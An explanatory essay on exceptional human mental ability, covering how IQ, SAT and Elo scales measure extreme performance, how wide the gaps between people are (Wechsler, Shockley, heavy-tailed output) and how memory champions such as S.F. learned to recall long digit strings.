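# Exceptional human minds and the limits of intelligence

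## How is extreme ability measured?

Exceptional mental ability is performance on a mental task, such as remembering, calculating or playing chess, that very few people can match. Psychologists study it using tests, competition records and biographies. Some of the best-known cases have numerical scores. The Norwegian chess player Magnus Carlsen reached his peak rating of 2,882 in May 2014, according to Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. In the early 1980s, 320 children under 13 scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics, or at least 630 in verbal reasoning, on the SAT, a college entrance examination for American 17-year-olds. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed them into adulthood in *Top 1 in 10,000*. Marilyn vos Savant, later a newspaper columnist, scored an IQ of 228 on an intelligence test at age ten. Warne, in *Who Is Marilyn vos Savant?*, traces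 that figure to 1956, but it is almost meaningless. The three scales have little in common.

"The range of intelligence" is also an ambiguous phrase. It can mean how much people differ, which is the distance on some task between an ordinary adult or a beginner and the best human. This is the human range in the strict sense. The phrase can also mean how far a human brain could exceed the best on record if genes, upbringing and training all turned out better than they ever have, or how far any mind could go, whether or not it is made of neurons. Tests and records are direct evidence only of how much people differ, and the limits of that range don't show what other kinds of minds could do. Similarly, adults rarely reach one and a half times the average human height, but giraffes grow much taller than that.

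### IQ as a rank

An IQ is a rank that test makers have turned into a number. They give the test to a sample of people of each age, called the norming sample, and put the raw scores in order. They then match each rank to a point on the normal curve, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve on which most people lie near the average and ever fewer lie further out. The unit of distance along the curve is the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread; about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. By convention the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, so that

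IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of SDs above the average. Someone who outscores 97.7% of people of the same age is two SDs up and has an IQ of 130. An IQ of 150 means outscoring about 99.96%.

No IQ score marks the absence of intelligence, so the ratio of two scores isn't meaningful. An IQ of 150 does not mean being one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. If test makers had set the average at 500 and kept the standard deviation at 15, the same two people would have scored 550 and 500, a gap of 10%. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts IQ scores with inches and litres, which start from a true zero.

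Psychologists disagree about whether a given difference in IQ points means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Russell Warne (2025), in *Measurement and IQ Score Properties*, an article for the test vendor Riot IQ, treats IQ like temperature in Celsius, so that the ten points from 80 to 90 equal the ten from 110 to 120. Haier also calls IQ an interval scale, which means that equal differences are equivalent, but he largely contradicts this by holding that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* argues that IQs are ordinal at best, meaning that they only rank people. The sceptics have the stronger case, at least far from the average, because the equal steps come from a normal curve that the test makers chose.

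People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even tests as different as defining words and completing patterns. General intelligence, or g, is the statistical factor behind this tendency. It typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. It also doesn't depend much on which tests are used. Deary, Cox and Hill note in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* that two diverse sets of tests, taken by the same large sample, yield g factors that correlate highly. The cause of g is still unknown. Many researchers think it is a real property of the mind that drives performance on every test, while others think it only summarizes performance and causes nothing. An IQ is an estimate of g, and some tests estimate it better than others.

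Some evidence suggests that g explains less of the variation in test scores among very able people. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a sample of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren in which a single common component accounted for 43.6% of the variance in seven subtests among children with low verbal reasoning scores and 36.2% among those with high scores. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports that other studies conflict and that the effect seems weak. If the effect is real, a single number describes an exceptional person slightly less well than it describes an average one.

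### How rare is a high score?

Since an IQ states a rank, anyone with a table of the normal curve can turn it back into a rarity.

| IQ | SDs above average | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.3 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 228 | 8.53 | 1 in 140 quadrillion |

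An IQ score reflects a person's rank in the population, so the scale effectively ends at about 195. Among some 8 billion people, the highest scorer should be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, however capable that person is. Doubling the world's population would raise the top score by less than two points. We would expect a score of 200 only in a population more than nine times as large as today's, and a score of 228 only in one roughly 18 million times as large. IQ therefore cannot measure how far a human brain, or any other mind, might go. A mind a thousand times as capable as the best human would rank first and score about 195.

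Vos Savant's score of 228 came from an older formula. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and testers multiplied the result by 100. Just past her tenth birthday, vos Savant performed at a mental age of 22 years and 11 months, according to Riot IQ. Dividing those 275 months by a little over 120 and multiplying by 100 gives about 228. The formula makes some sense for comparing schoolchildren but none for adults, because a 40-year-old would need a mental age of 91 to have an IQ of 228.

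Guinness World Records dropped its "highest IQ" category in 1990 because it judged the scores too unreliable, as BBC Science Focus noted in *This is the highest IQ recorded in the world in 2026* (2026). The same article ranks the physicist Christopher Hirata second with a reputed IQ of 225, which, like 228, is impossible as a rank. John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his speed of thought, has no recorded IQ. Differences between tests also inflate the numbers. Some set the standard deviation (SD) at 16 or 24 points, according to the short history of testing in *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*. A person four SDs above the average scores 160 on the usual scale, 164 with an SD of 16 and 196 with an SD of 24, but is equally rare in each case.

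### Where tests run out

Intelligence tests reach practical limits well below 195. Every test has a ceiling, the highest score it can record, and it can't distinguish between people who reach it. The norms near the top are also based on few people. Pearson, the publisher of the WISC-V, an intelligence test for ages 6 to 16, built its norms on 2,200 children, about 200 for each year of age. The best of 200 children stands at roughly IQ 139, so scores much above that rest largely on extrapolation. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) reported in *Extended Norms* that only 16 children in the whole sample reached 150 on any of the test's composite scores. The current adult test has a norming sample of 2,020 people in all, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025). Haier points out that measurement error is also often larger for high scores.

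Raiford and colleagues tried to raise the WISC-V's ceiling by counting marks beyond those needed for the top ordinary score. On Block Design, where a child copies patterns with blocks, a child who has just turned six gets the top ordinary score with 39 to 41 of the 58 available marks, so at least 17 marks make no difference. A child nearly 12 needs 52, which leaves only six. The extended tables include these extra marks and run up to a composite score of 210, which on a normal curve about one child in nine trillion would reach. Among 108 highly gifted children, however, the highest full-scale IQ rose only from 156 to 162, and the average rose by little more than a point.

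Harder tests measure extreme ability better. Davidson Institute's *Discovering highly gifted students* recounts that the psychologist Julian Stanley, drawing on earlier work by Leta Hollingworth, began nationwide talent searches in 1971 for pupils who had "hit the ceiling" of the tests for their own school year. Pupils at or above about the 97th percentile, usually 12-year-olds, took the SAT, a practice called above-level testing. Children who had scored alike on the easier test now had different scores. Lubinski and colleagues give such pupils' average as about 430 in mathematics, with a standard deviation of 85, and 370 in the verbal part, with a standard deviation of 75. The 320 children who scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part were about 1 in 10,000 for their age in that ability.

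Those scores are solid evidence, but the IQs that Lubinski and colleagues estimated from them, which averaged 186, are not. They assumed that a combined SAT score of 800 marked the top 1% in general intelligence, 2.32 SDs above the average, and added another SD, or 16 IQ points, for every 141 SAT points beyond it. For the 62 children who were about equally strong in both parts, with averages of 719 and 632, this gives an IQ of about 200. But 141 points was the SD among children already selected from roughly the top 3%, and on a normal curve the SD within the top 3% is only about a third of the SD of the whole population. They therefore added far too much IQ for every 141 points. An IQ of 186 on their scale belongs to one person in 26 million, so finding 160 children above it would take a population of some four billion 12-year-olds. A rarity of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to an IQ of about 156.

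### Digits, seconds and Elo points

Some feats can be measured in real units, such as digits or seconds, without a norming sample. Digit span is the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once, and for most adults it is about seven. A person who repeats 14 has recalled twice as many, and a person who scores zero has recalled none. Time can be compared in the same way, which is why the psychologist Arthur Jensen wanted to replace IQ with response times in milliseconds, as Haier describes. But these units measure the result rather than the capacity behind it, so recalling twice as many digits may not require twice the memory.

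Chess offers neither a count nor a stopwatch, only wins, draws and losses. Arpad Elo built a scale out of those. In his system the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Suppose Carlsen at his peak of 2,882 plays someone rated 2,682. Then d is 200, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76, so he should score about 76 points from 100 games. With a gap of 400, the formula gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The official table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), gives 0.92 for the same gap because it follows the normal curve that Elo originally assumed.

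The formula's predictions are fairly accurate. Berg compared them with the results of about 2.1 million games, mostly between strong players, and found two modest errors. The formula leaves out the advantage of playing white, which is worth about 35 points, and it slightly underestimates how well weaker players do against stronger ones.

Elo's unit also differs from IQ's because it is based on how much a single player's performance varies, rather than on the differences between people. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) sets 200 points as the width of a class in which the weakest member on a good day plays about as well as the strongest on a bad one. The scale therefore has no built-in upper limit, which matters when measuring extreme ability. Anyone who could score 76% against Carlsen would deserve a rating 200 points above his, and someone who could score 76% against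 that player would deserve 200 more, however few people play chess.

Elo ratings have no true zero, so a rating of 2,800 does not represent twice the ability of a rating of 1,400. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players linked by games against each other or against shared opponents. The results that go with a given difference can also change over time. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) describes an analysis of 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 in which results did not follow the official table of expected scores. In March 2024 FIDE corrected the scale by raising every rating below 2,000 by 40% of its distance from 2,000. Without playing any games, a player rated 1,500 rose to 1,700 and one rated 1,900 rose to 1,940. The gap between them shrank from 400 points to 240, and the stronger player's expected score fell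 from 0.91 to 0.80.

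## How far apart are the best people and ordinary people?

In 1935 the American psychologist David Wechsler, who later gave his name to the tests now sold as the WISC-V and WAIS-5, tried to answer this for every human capacity on which he could find good data. For his book *The Range of Human Capacities* he collected some ninety sets of measurements, on groups of between about 200 and nearly 100,000 people. He covered bodies as well as minds. For each capacity he worked out what the second-best and the 999th of every thousand people could do, and divided one figure by the other. The British psychologist William Stephenson listed some of the results in his review of *The Range of Human Capacities*:

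| Capacity | Ratio of 2nd to 999th in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height (96,239 American soldiers) | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning to substitute one set of symbols for another | 3.81 |

The ratios are surprisingly small. Wechsler once suggested that the largest possible ratio was 2.718, the mathematical constant *e*, and most of his figures fall within that limit, though the learning task exceeds it. Stephenson also noticed that the ratios tend to be higher for more complex capacities.

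These figures compare people near the top with people near the bottom, so they overstate the gap between the best people and ordinary people. If ordinary card sorters are about midway between the two extremes, the second-fastest person in a thousand is only about one and a half times as fast as an ordinary sorter.

### Whom Wechsler left out

Wechsler dropped the first and last person in every thousand because a single extreme measurement is often a mistake. He avoided the standard deviation because few of his data sets followed a normal curve. Stephenson thought both decisions reasonable, and for a study of the general population they are. But the first excludes the top one in a thousand, which today means about eight million people for any given capacity. That group includes Carlsen in chess and, in mathematics, the children who scored 700 on the SAT before they were 13. Wechsler's book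 therefore doesn't show how far the most exceptional people are from everyone else.

The ratio between the tallest and shortest people depends heavily on who is measured. Wechsler's ratio of 1.28 came from soldiers, and armies turn away very short men. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, an overview by a group that studies the future of AI, gives a ratio of about 1.5 for common differences in height and about four for the most extreme. On mental tasks, some people score zero because they can't do the task at all. The best score can't be divided by zero, and dividing it by a score just above zero gives an enormous ratio.

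"Capacity" in Wechsler's title is also misleading. He used the word to mean ability, as the psychologist Eric Turkheimer complains in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*. A person's capacity is the most they could achieve, whereas Wechsler's ratios describe what people could do on the day they were tested. Few people practise sorting cards, so most of his subjects probably had a similar amount of experience. In chess or mathematics, the best have trained for years and most other people have not, which ought to make the differences much larger.

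### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics, found much larger differences in scientific work. For his 1957 paper *On the statistics of individual variations of productivity in research laboratories*, he counted the papers and patents of staff at industrial laboratories, national laboratories and university departments. Most researchers produced little and a few produced a great deal. According to AI Impacts, the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the most numerous.

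Shockley's explanation was that a researcher has to succeed at eight different things to produce a paper, and that failing at any one of them is enough to prevent it. An ecologist's essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, lists them: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper to a journal, and persisting with the changes the journal requires.

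Let p₁ be a researcher's chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the chance of clearing the second, and so on. The rate at which that person publishes is then proportional to the product of all eight:

output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₈

A researcher who is 50% better than a typical one at every hurdle has 1.5 times as many projects left after the first hurdle. After two the advantage is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times, and after four it is about five times. After all eight it is 1.5⁸, or about 26 times, even though the researcher is only 50% better at each hurdle.

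The same model explains the shape of Shockley's data. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal curve. So the logarithm of output should follow a normal curve, and output itself should be lognormal, with most people bunched at the low end and a long tail to the right. Shockley found roughly this pattern in papers and patents.

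One serious weakness can cancel most of the advantage of several strengths. Someone who is 50% better than a typical colleague at seven hurdles, but has only a tenth of the usual chance of submitting the paper, produces 1.5⁷ × 0.1, or about 1.7, times as much. A scientist's productivity therefore depends on more than the quality of their ideas.

The figure of 26 needs some caution, though. A probability can't exceed 1, so a person can be 50% better at a hurdle only if the typical chance of clearing it is below two-thirds. A reader of the essay also worked out that if the eight abilities were unrelated, only about 4 in 1,000 researchers (0.5⁸) would be above average at all of them, and far fewer would be 50% better at all of them. General intelligence probably links the abilities to some extent, but nobody has shown that the link is strong enough to make such people common.

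A lognormal curve doesn't prove that hurdles are the cause, either. Several readers of the essay preferred to explain it by the Matthew effect, or cumulative advantage, in which researchers who succeed early get more money, better posts and more students, and so succeed again. Suppose two researchers are equally able, but early luck makes one's output grow 10% a year faster than the other's. After 25 years the lucky one is publishing almost 11 times as much. Collaboration also distorts the counts, because ten papers with five authors each add fifty to the total if every author gets full credit. Shockley himself offered another mechanism, in which thinking is multiplicative because it depends on associations between ideas. For example, someone with 20 ideas has 190 possible pairs, compared with only 45 for someone with ten. All of these processes can produce a few people with very high totals,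 so we can't tell from the totals alone which of them is at work.

### Tenfold programmers and zeros in mathematics

Computer programmers supposedly differ tenfold in productivity. AI Impacts repeats the figure but adds that it is disputed. Even if it is right, it is hard to interpret without knowing how many programmers were compared, and whether the best was compared with the worst or with a typical programmer. If productivity is lognormal and the best of ten programmers is typically ten times as productive as the worst, then the best of 1,000 drawn from the same population would be about 130 times as productive as the worst. In the group of ten, the best would be only about three times as productive as a typical member.

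The Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, produces even more extreme results. In one year that AI Impacts cites, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Most entrants are already good at mathematics, so the gap between the winner and the general public must be larger still. But the size of the gap also depends on how hard the questions are. The Putnam is too hard to show differences among most people, just as intelligence tests are too easy to show differences among the ablest. The winner would hardly stand out on a school algebra exam, because nearly all the entrants would get close to full marks.

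AI Impacts cites these gaps in a debate about whether humans occupy a narrow band of possible intelligence, but concedes that it isn't clear how common they are. It is also unclear how much the gaps are due to general mental ability, as opposed to learning, temperament or several unrelated skills.

### Bell curve or heavy tail?

Managers have traditionally assumed that performance at work follows a normal curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, tested this on 198 samples containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that a power law fits individual performance better than a normal curve across industries, types of job and measures of performance.

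A power law has a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are much more common than on a normal curve. Suppose that 1 in 100 researchers publishes at least 20 papers, and that each doubling of the number of papers cuts the proportion to a quarter. Then 1 in 400 publishes at least 40 papers and 1 in 1,600 at least 80. On a normal curve with an average of 10 papers and a standard deviation of 3, about 1 in 2,300 researchers would publish at least 20, and we would not expect to find anyone with 40 even among all the people who have ever lived. If O'Boyle and Aguinis are right, we should expect star performers in many professions.

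The main objection to the study concerns what it counted as performance. SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, lists the measures: articles in the journals of each discipline for professors, awards or nominations for entertainers, re-elections for politicians, and scores and wins for athletes. *If you redefine “performance,” magical things happen* (2015), a critical post on the blog mathbabe, starts with a group of competitors who are all talented and driven and have all put serious resources into the contest. Competitions give very unequal rewards even when the competitors are similar, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

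The Elo formula can show how strong this effect is. A player rated 200 points above the rest of the field should score about 76% against each opponent. If that means winning 76% of matches, the player's chance of winning a 128-player knockout tournament, which takes seven wins in a row, is 0.76⁷, or about 15%. A player of the same strength as the field has a chance of 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. Over a career, the stronger player would win about 19 times as many tournaments. Judged only by trophies, the stronger player would look like a superstar, even though the weaker player would win about one in four of their games against each other.

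Selection can also make a normally distributed ability look lopsided. Professional athletes and professors are already far above average in the relevant abilities, so a study of them covers only the right-hand end of the curve, where the number of people falls steeply. Among people at least two standard deviations above average, only about 6% are at least three standard deviations above it, so most of the group is close to the cutoff and a few members are far above it.

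O'Boyle and Aguinis tested only whether the normal curve or the power law fitted each sample better. Lopsided counts will usually fit the normal curve worse, but that doesn't make the power law correct, and Shockley's lognormal curve is an obvious alternative. Later researchers, including Aguinis, moved from asking whether output is normally distributed to asking how heavy its tail is. This is a better question because the answer can vary by occupation.

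In more ordinary jobs the differences are smaller. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) found that the standard deviation (SD) of workers' output was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex jobs and 48% in highly complex ones. In a simple job, a worker one SD above average therefore produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one SD below average, and in a highly complex job 2.8 times as much. Sales jobs, analysed separately, had considerably larger differences.

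Even these results don't quite fit a normal curve. If output in complex jobs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 48% of the average, about 2% of workers would produce less than nothing. Output is therefore probably somewhat skewed wherever it varies widely, and O'Boyle and Aguinis are right that the normal curve is a poor default for it. Their case that ability is as unequal as output is much weaker.

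### How the unit decides the answer

If one person answers 90% of questions correctly and another answers 99%, the second is 10% more accurate and makes a tenth as many errors. Both measures of the gap are correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. The difference is slight in a quiz, but in a 50-step calculation where any mistake ruins the result, the first person succeeds 0.5% of the time and the second 61%, about 117 times as often.

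Some of Wechsler's own ratios depend on where the scale's zero is set. A body temperature of 37.5°C is 1.04 times one of 36°C, but the ratio between the same two temperatures is 1.03 in Fahrenheit and 1.005 in kelvin, which starts from absolute zero. His ratio of 2.30 for IQ has the same problem, because IQ has no true zero.

Stephenson made a related objection in his review. University College London gave an intelligence test to about 400 applicants every year, and the scores at Wechsler's two positions were 50 and 400, an eightfold difference among people who were presumably brighter and more alike than the general population. Stephenson argued that a longer test would widen the gap, and that a wide enough range of people would push the ratio into the hundreds. He accepted Wechsler's small ratios for the body but expected much larger ones for the mind, since "all depends on what one takes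 to be 'units of amount.'"

He was right about the units, but if a test maker can stretch a ratio from two to eight by changing the test, neither number is a fact about the mind. Physical units such as seconds are less arbitrary, but the ratio still varies with the task. AI Impacts estimates that the fastest runners are twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. The ratio also depends on what is measured. Shockley noticed that the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100% more than the average one while producing ten times as much. A study of salaries would therefore find a much smaller gap than a study of papers.

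### Small differences, multiplied

Wechsler's small ratios and Shockley's large ones are compatible. Suppose each of Shockley's eight hurdles depends on a separate lognormal ability, and the second and 999th person in a thousand differ by a factor of 2.5 on each, as Wechsler found for card sorting. If the abilities are unrelated, most people's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out, and the ratio for the final output is 2.5 raised to the power of √8, or about 13. If the same people are best at everything, nothing cancels out and the ratio is 2.5⁸, or about 1,500. Real mental abilities are somewhere between these extremes, because they are related but far from identical. Even a ratio of 13 is enough to produce Shockley's tenfold differences.

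Wechsler had similarly suspected that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to a vast difference in what they achieve. Stephenson believed that Wechsler was contradicting himself. Wechsler's view is consistent, though it may not be the right account of scientific eminence.

People usually differ only two- or threefold in elementary capacities such as sorting cards, leaving aside the most extreme people. In compound achievements such as a body of research, they can easily differ tenfold or more. A gap in achievement doesn't imply an equally large gap in ability. A scientist with ten times as many papers as a colleague may be ten times as good at one essential thing, or only a third better at each of eight, since 1.33⁸ is about 10. The scientist may even be no better at any of them and have had a lucky start.

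## How do memory champions memorise so much?

People of similar ability can come to differ greatly in how many digits they can remember. Until the late 1970s, the longest recorded digit spans were around 20, about three times the usual seven. Chase and Ericsson noted in *Skill and Working Memory* (1982) that most of these belonged to mental calculators. Psychologists used digit span to measure short-term memory, which holds a handful of items for a few seconds and whose capacity they considered one of the most fixed features of the mind. An American student with an ordinary memory then learned to repeat 82 digits.

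### From seven digits to 82

The student was Steve Faloon, whom the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson of Carnegie Mellon University called S.F. in their papers. From May 1978 he came to their laboratory for about an hour a day, two to five days a week. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second and S.F. tried to repeat them in order. The next string was longer if he succeeded and shorter if he failed. He then described what he had been thinking.

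On the first day, S.F. could repeat seven digits. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that by the fourth day S.F. could manage eight or nine and thought he had reached his limit. The next day he repeated a string of ten digits and then one of eleven. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) puts that day's performance four standard deviations above the previous day's. It was also the first day S.F. mentioned using a memory aid.

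He kept improving for two years. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) that his span rose from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, and that he matched lifelong memory experts on other digit tests. He reached 82 before the experiment ended, after 264 sessions.

Practice does not seem to have enlarged his short-term memory. When Chase and Ericsson switched him from digits to consonants after three months, his span fell to about six.

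### Digits as running times

S.F. was a very good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he started to think of groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a mile time close to the world record. Many groups make no sense as times, so after about 60 sessions he added ages and years. He remembered 896 as a very old man, aged 89.6, and 1943 as a date near the end of the Second World War. After 100 sessions he could code 95% of the digits he heard. About 65% became running times, 25% ages, and the rest years or numerical patterns.

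These codes worked because they were specific. Many people notice that the digits in a group rise or are all odd, but so many groups fit those descriptions that people soon mix them up. After three months, S.F. could use his knowledge of running to distinguish 81 kinds of mile time, so he rarely used the same description twice in a session.

Chase and Ericsson tested his account. On day 42 they gave him strings designed to avoid running times and easy patterns, and his average span dropped from 15.9 to 12.7. On day 47 they gave him strings made entirely of running times, and it rose from 15.3 to 19.5. The drop probably understates how much he depended on the codes, because he found ways to use them anyway. He remembered 564, which isn't a valid time, as a "converted" 6:04 mile, and he shifted the boundaries between groups so that some groups became times.

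### Keeping the groups in order

A span of 80 digits requires more than good codes. Chase and Ericsson pointed out in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (1979) that if S.F. could hold seven items in short-term memory and each stood for four digits, he should have stopped at 28. Another participant's results showed that the real limit is lower. She invented codes based on dates and times, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She improved about as fast as S.F. at first, but got stuck at about 18 digits, or four groups, and left after around 100 hours.

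Unlike her, S.F. decided how to divide each string before he heard it, and he attached each code to a position in that plan. Chase and Ericsson called this a retrieval structure, a prepared set of memory cues in a fixed order. At first he used three groups of four digits and kept repeating the last six to himself, which got him to 18. With more than three or four groups, he lost track of the order. On day 32 he began to cluster the groups, with groups of four digits in one cluster and groups of three in another. When the clusters became too big, he arranged them into larger clusters. At 80 digits he was using about 22 groups on three levels, and he never had to keep more than about four things in order at any level.

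The table shows how he could have used the simpler, two-level plan on an invented string, 3492573289635760418. It uses his actual coding rules.

| Digits | Position in the plan | What he remembers |
|---|---|---|
| 3492 | First group of four | A mile in 3:49.2, near the world record |
| 5732 | Second group of four | Ten miles in 57:32 |
| 896 | First group of three | A very old man, aged 89.6 |
| 357 | Second group of three | A mile in 3:57, just under four minutes |
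| 60418 | The end | The sound of the digits |

When he hears 3 and 4, he recognises the start of a running time. The 9 narrows it down to a near-record mile, and the final 2 gives the tenths of a second. He runs four to seven seconds behind the experimenter, so he is still coding this group when he hears the next one. The digits 896 can't be a time, because 8:96 would have 96 seconds, so he treats them as an age. When the string ends, he has four meaningful descriptions and only five loose digits. He goes over the clusters in his head, usually for 30 seconds to two minutes, then recites from the beginning. He uses the position "first group of four" to recall the near-record mile, and the mile to recall 3492.

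The last step, recovering the exact digits from the description, is the least well explained, because "near-record mile" would fit 3493 as well as 3492. Chase and Ericsson assumed that S.F. also stored a trace of the exact digits and that the description helped him find it, but they had no direct evidence of how he did so.

Chase and Ericsson had much better evidence that the groups were in long-term memory. When S.F. had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before answering, he lost only the last group, the one he had been repeating to himself. At the start of the experiment he could remember almost nothing from a session once it was over, but after two years he could recall more than 90% of the digits he had heard in the hour. His response times also reflected the plan. When the researchers named one group and asked for its neighbour, he took 4.4 seconds if both were in the same cluster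 and 10.1 seconds if they weren't.

S.F. had nearly finished inventing codes and plans after 100 hours, yet his digit span kept growing for another 150. Chase and Ericsson think the later gains came from speed. After 50 hours of practice, he couldn't code digits at all when the experimenter read three per second, and his span fell back to eight or nine. After 250 hours, he could code one or two groups at that rate, which gave him a span of about 11.

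This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* that there is "seemingly no limit" to what practice can achieve. S.F. was still improving when he stopped, so nobody found his limit at one digit per second. But tripling the speed took away most of what he had gained, because his memory for digits was now limited by how fast he could code them.

### The same skill in other fields

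Chase and Ericsson used these findings to develop a theory of skilled memory. It holds that experts connect new material to things they already know, store it under cues prepared in advance, and get faster at both with practice. The theory would explain why people who have never trained their memory can have an excellent memory for their own field.

Chess masters can reproduce a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, while novices remember three or four pieces, but masters lose this advantage when the pieces are in random positions. In a study of computer programmers, the most experienced could recall 18 lines of a real program but only six of a scrambled one. An experiment with go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones, separated the effect of knowledge from that of the material more clearly. The experimenters showed people the same position twice, rotating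 it and swapping the colours the second time, and described it once as go and once as gomoku. People recalled almost twice as many of the stones that mattered in the game they thought they were seeing.

Nobody had tested the chess masters' memories before they learned chess, so they might have had unusual memories all along. But Chase and Ericsson measured S.F.'s memory before he had any technique, and it was average.

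### Can anyone be taught to do it?

Two years of results from one student are weak evidence about people in general, so Chase and Ericsson taught the running-time system to another student, D.D., who reached 68 digits after 286 sessions. But D.D. was also an exceptional runner, and both he and S.F. were willing to practise for hundreds of hours. A participant who had no system and little motivation quit after a couple of weeks.

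A German group tried the method of loci, which needs no knowledge of running. A person memorises a familiar route, imagines each item at a place along it, and recalls the items in order by mentally walking the route again. For *Mnemonic Training for the Acquisition of Skilled Digit Memory*, Kliegl, Smith and colleagues (1987) took two students with ordinary memories on a tour of Berlin landmarks and had them learn the route by heart.

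One of the students, B.B., also learned a fixed noun for every pair of digits from 00 to 99. Each digit stood for a consonant, with 4 as *r*, 0 as *s*, 7 as *k* and 8 as *f*, so 40 became a rose and 78 became coffee. To memorise 4078, he could picture a giant rose in the botanical garden, the first stop on the route, and coffee flooding the museum, the second stop. With 40 landmarks he could store 80 digits. He had earlier done 300 trials of ordinary digit-span practice without a technique and had not improved at all. Using the nouns and landmarks, he recalled 80 random digits when he had five seconds for each digit. At two seconds per digit, he averaged fewer than six correct pairs.

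The other student, S.P., learned the dates of 100 historical events and used them to code groups of three digits. He turned 492 into 1492 and pictured Columbus at a landmark. He twice recalled 90 digits at one per second, more than S.F.'s record, but Kliegl and colleagues built those strings from only 25 groups, all of which he knew in advance.

This advantage can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A random digit carries log₂10, or 3.32 bits, so S.F.'s 82 digits carried 272 bits and B.B.'s 80 carried 266. A choice among 25 groups carries log₂25, or 4.64 bits, and S.P. made 30 such choices, for a total of 139 bits. His 90 digits therefore carried as much information as about 42 random ones. That is still six times an ordinary span, but it isn't evidence that a year of lessons can bring someone to S.F.'s level.

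Both students learned the codes and the route quickly. S.P. got 72 of 75 digits right on his first attempt with the full technique, when he could take as long as he liked. But learning to use the technique fast took months. S.F. likewise had his codes and plans long before he reached his best span.

### Cards, pi and memory athletes

Competitors at memory championships, usually called memory athletes, rely mainly on the method of loci and on images prepared in advance. They can learn 300 random words in 15 minutes without an error, according to *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance*. *Delaying memory decline* reports that Alexander Mullen memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 19.4 seconds and that Johannes Mallow memorised 504 digits in five minutes. Competitors have since beaten both marks.

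A shuffled deck carries about 226 bits. The first card can be any of 52, the second any of the remaining 51, and so on, which gives

52 × 51 × 50 × … × 1 ≈ 8 × 10⁶⁷

possible orders, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 225.6. A deck therefore holds as much information as 68 random digits, exactly D.D.'s best span. Mullen took it in at 11.6 bits per second, about three and a half times the rate at which S.F. heard his digits. Mallow's rate was 5.6 bits per second, but he kept it up for much longer.

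Mullen spent less than 0.4 seconds on each card. Even if he combined three cards into every image, he formed about one image a second. Psychologists once doubted that such speeds were possible. Kliegl and colleagues mention a 1970 estimate that even well-practised people need at least four seconds to fix an item at a place on their route.

Reciting the digits of pi tests something else, because people can prepare for as long as they like. Chao Lu of China recited 67,890 digits, a Guinness World Record at the time. *Neural evidence for the use of digit-image mnemonic in a superior memorist* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how he turned each pair of digits into one of 100 images and joined the images into vivid stories. Since 67,890 digits make 33,945 pairs, he must have used each image about 340 times on average. With so much repetition, he must have relied largely on the stories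 to remember the order of the digits.

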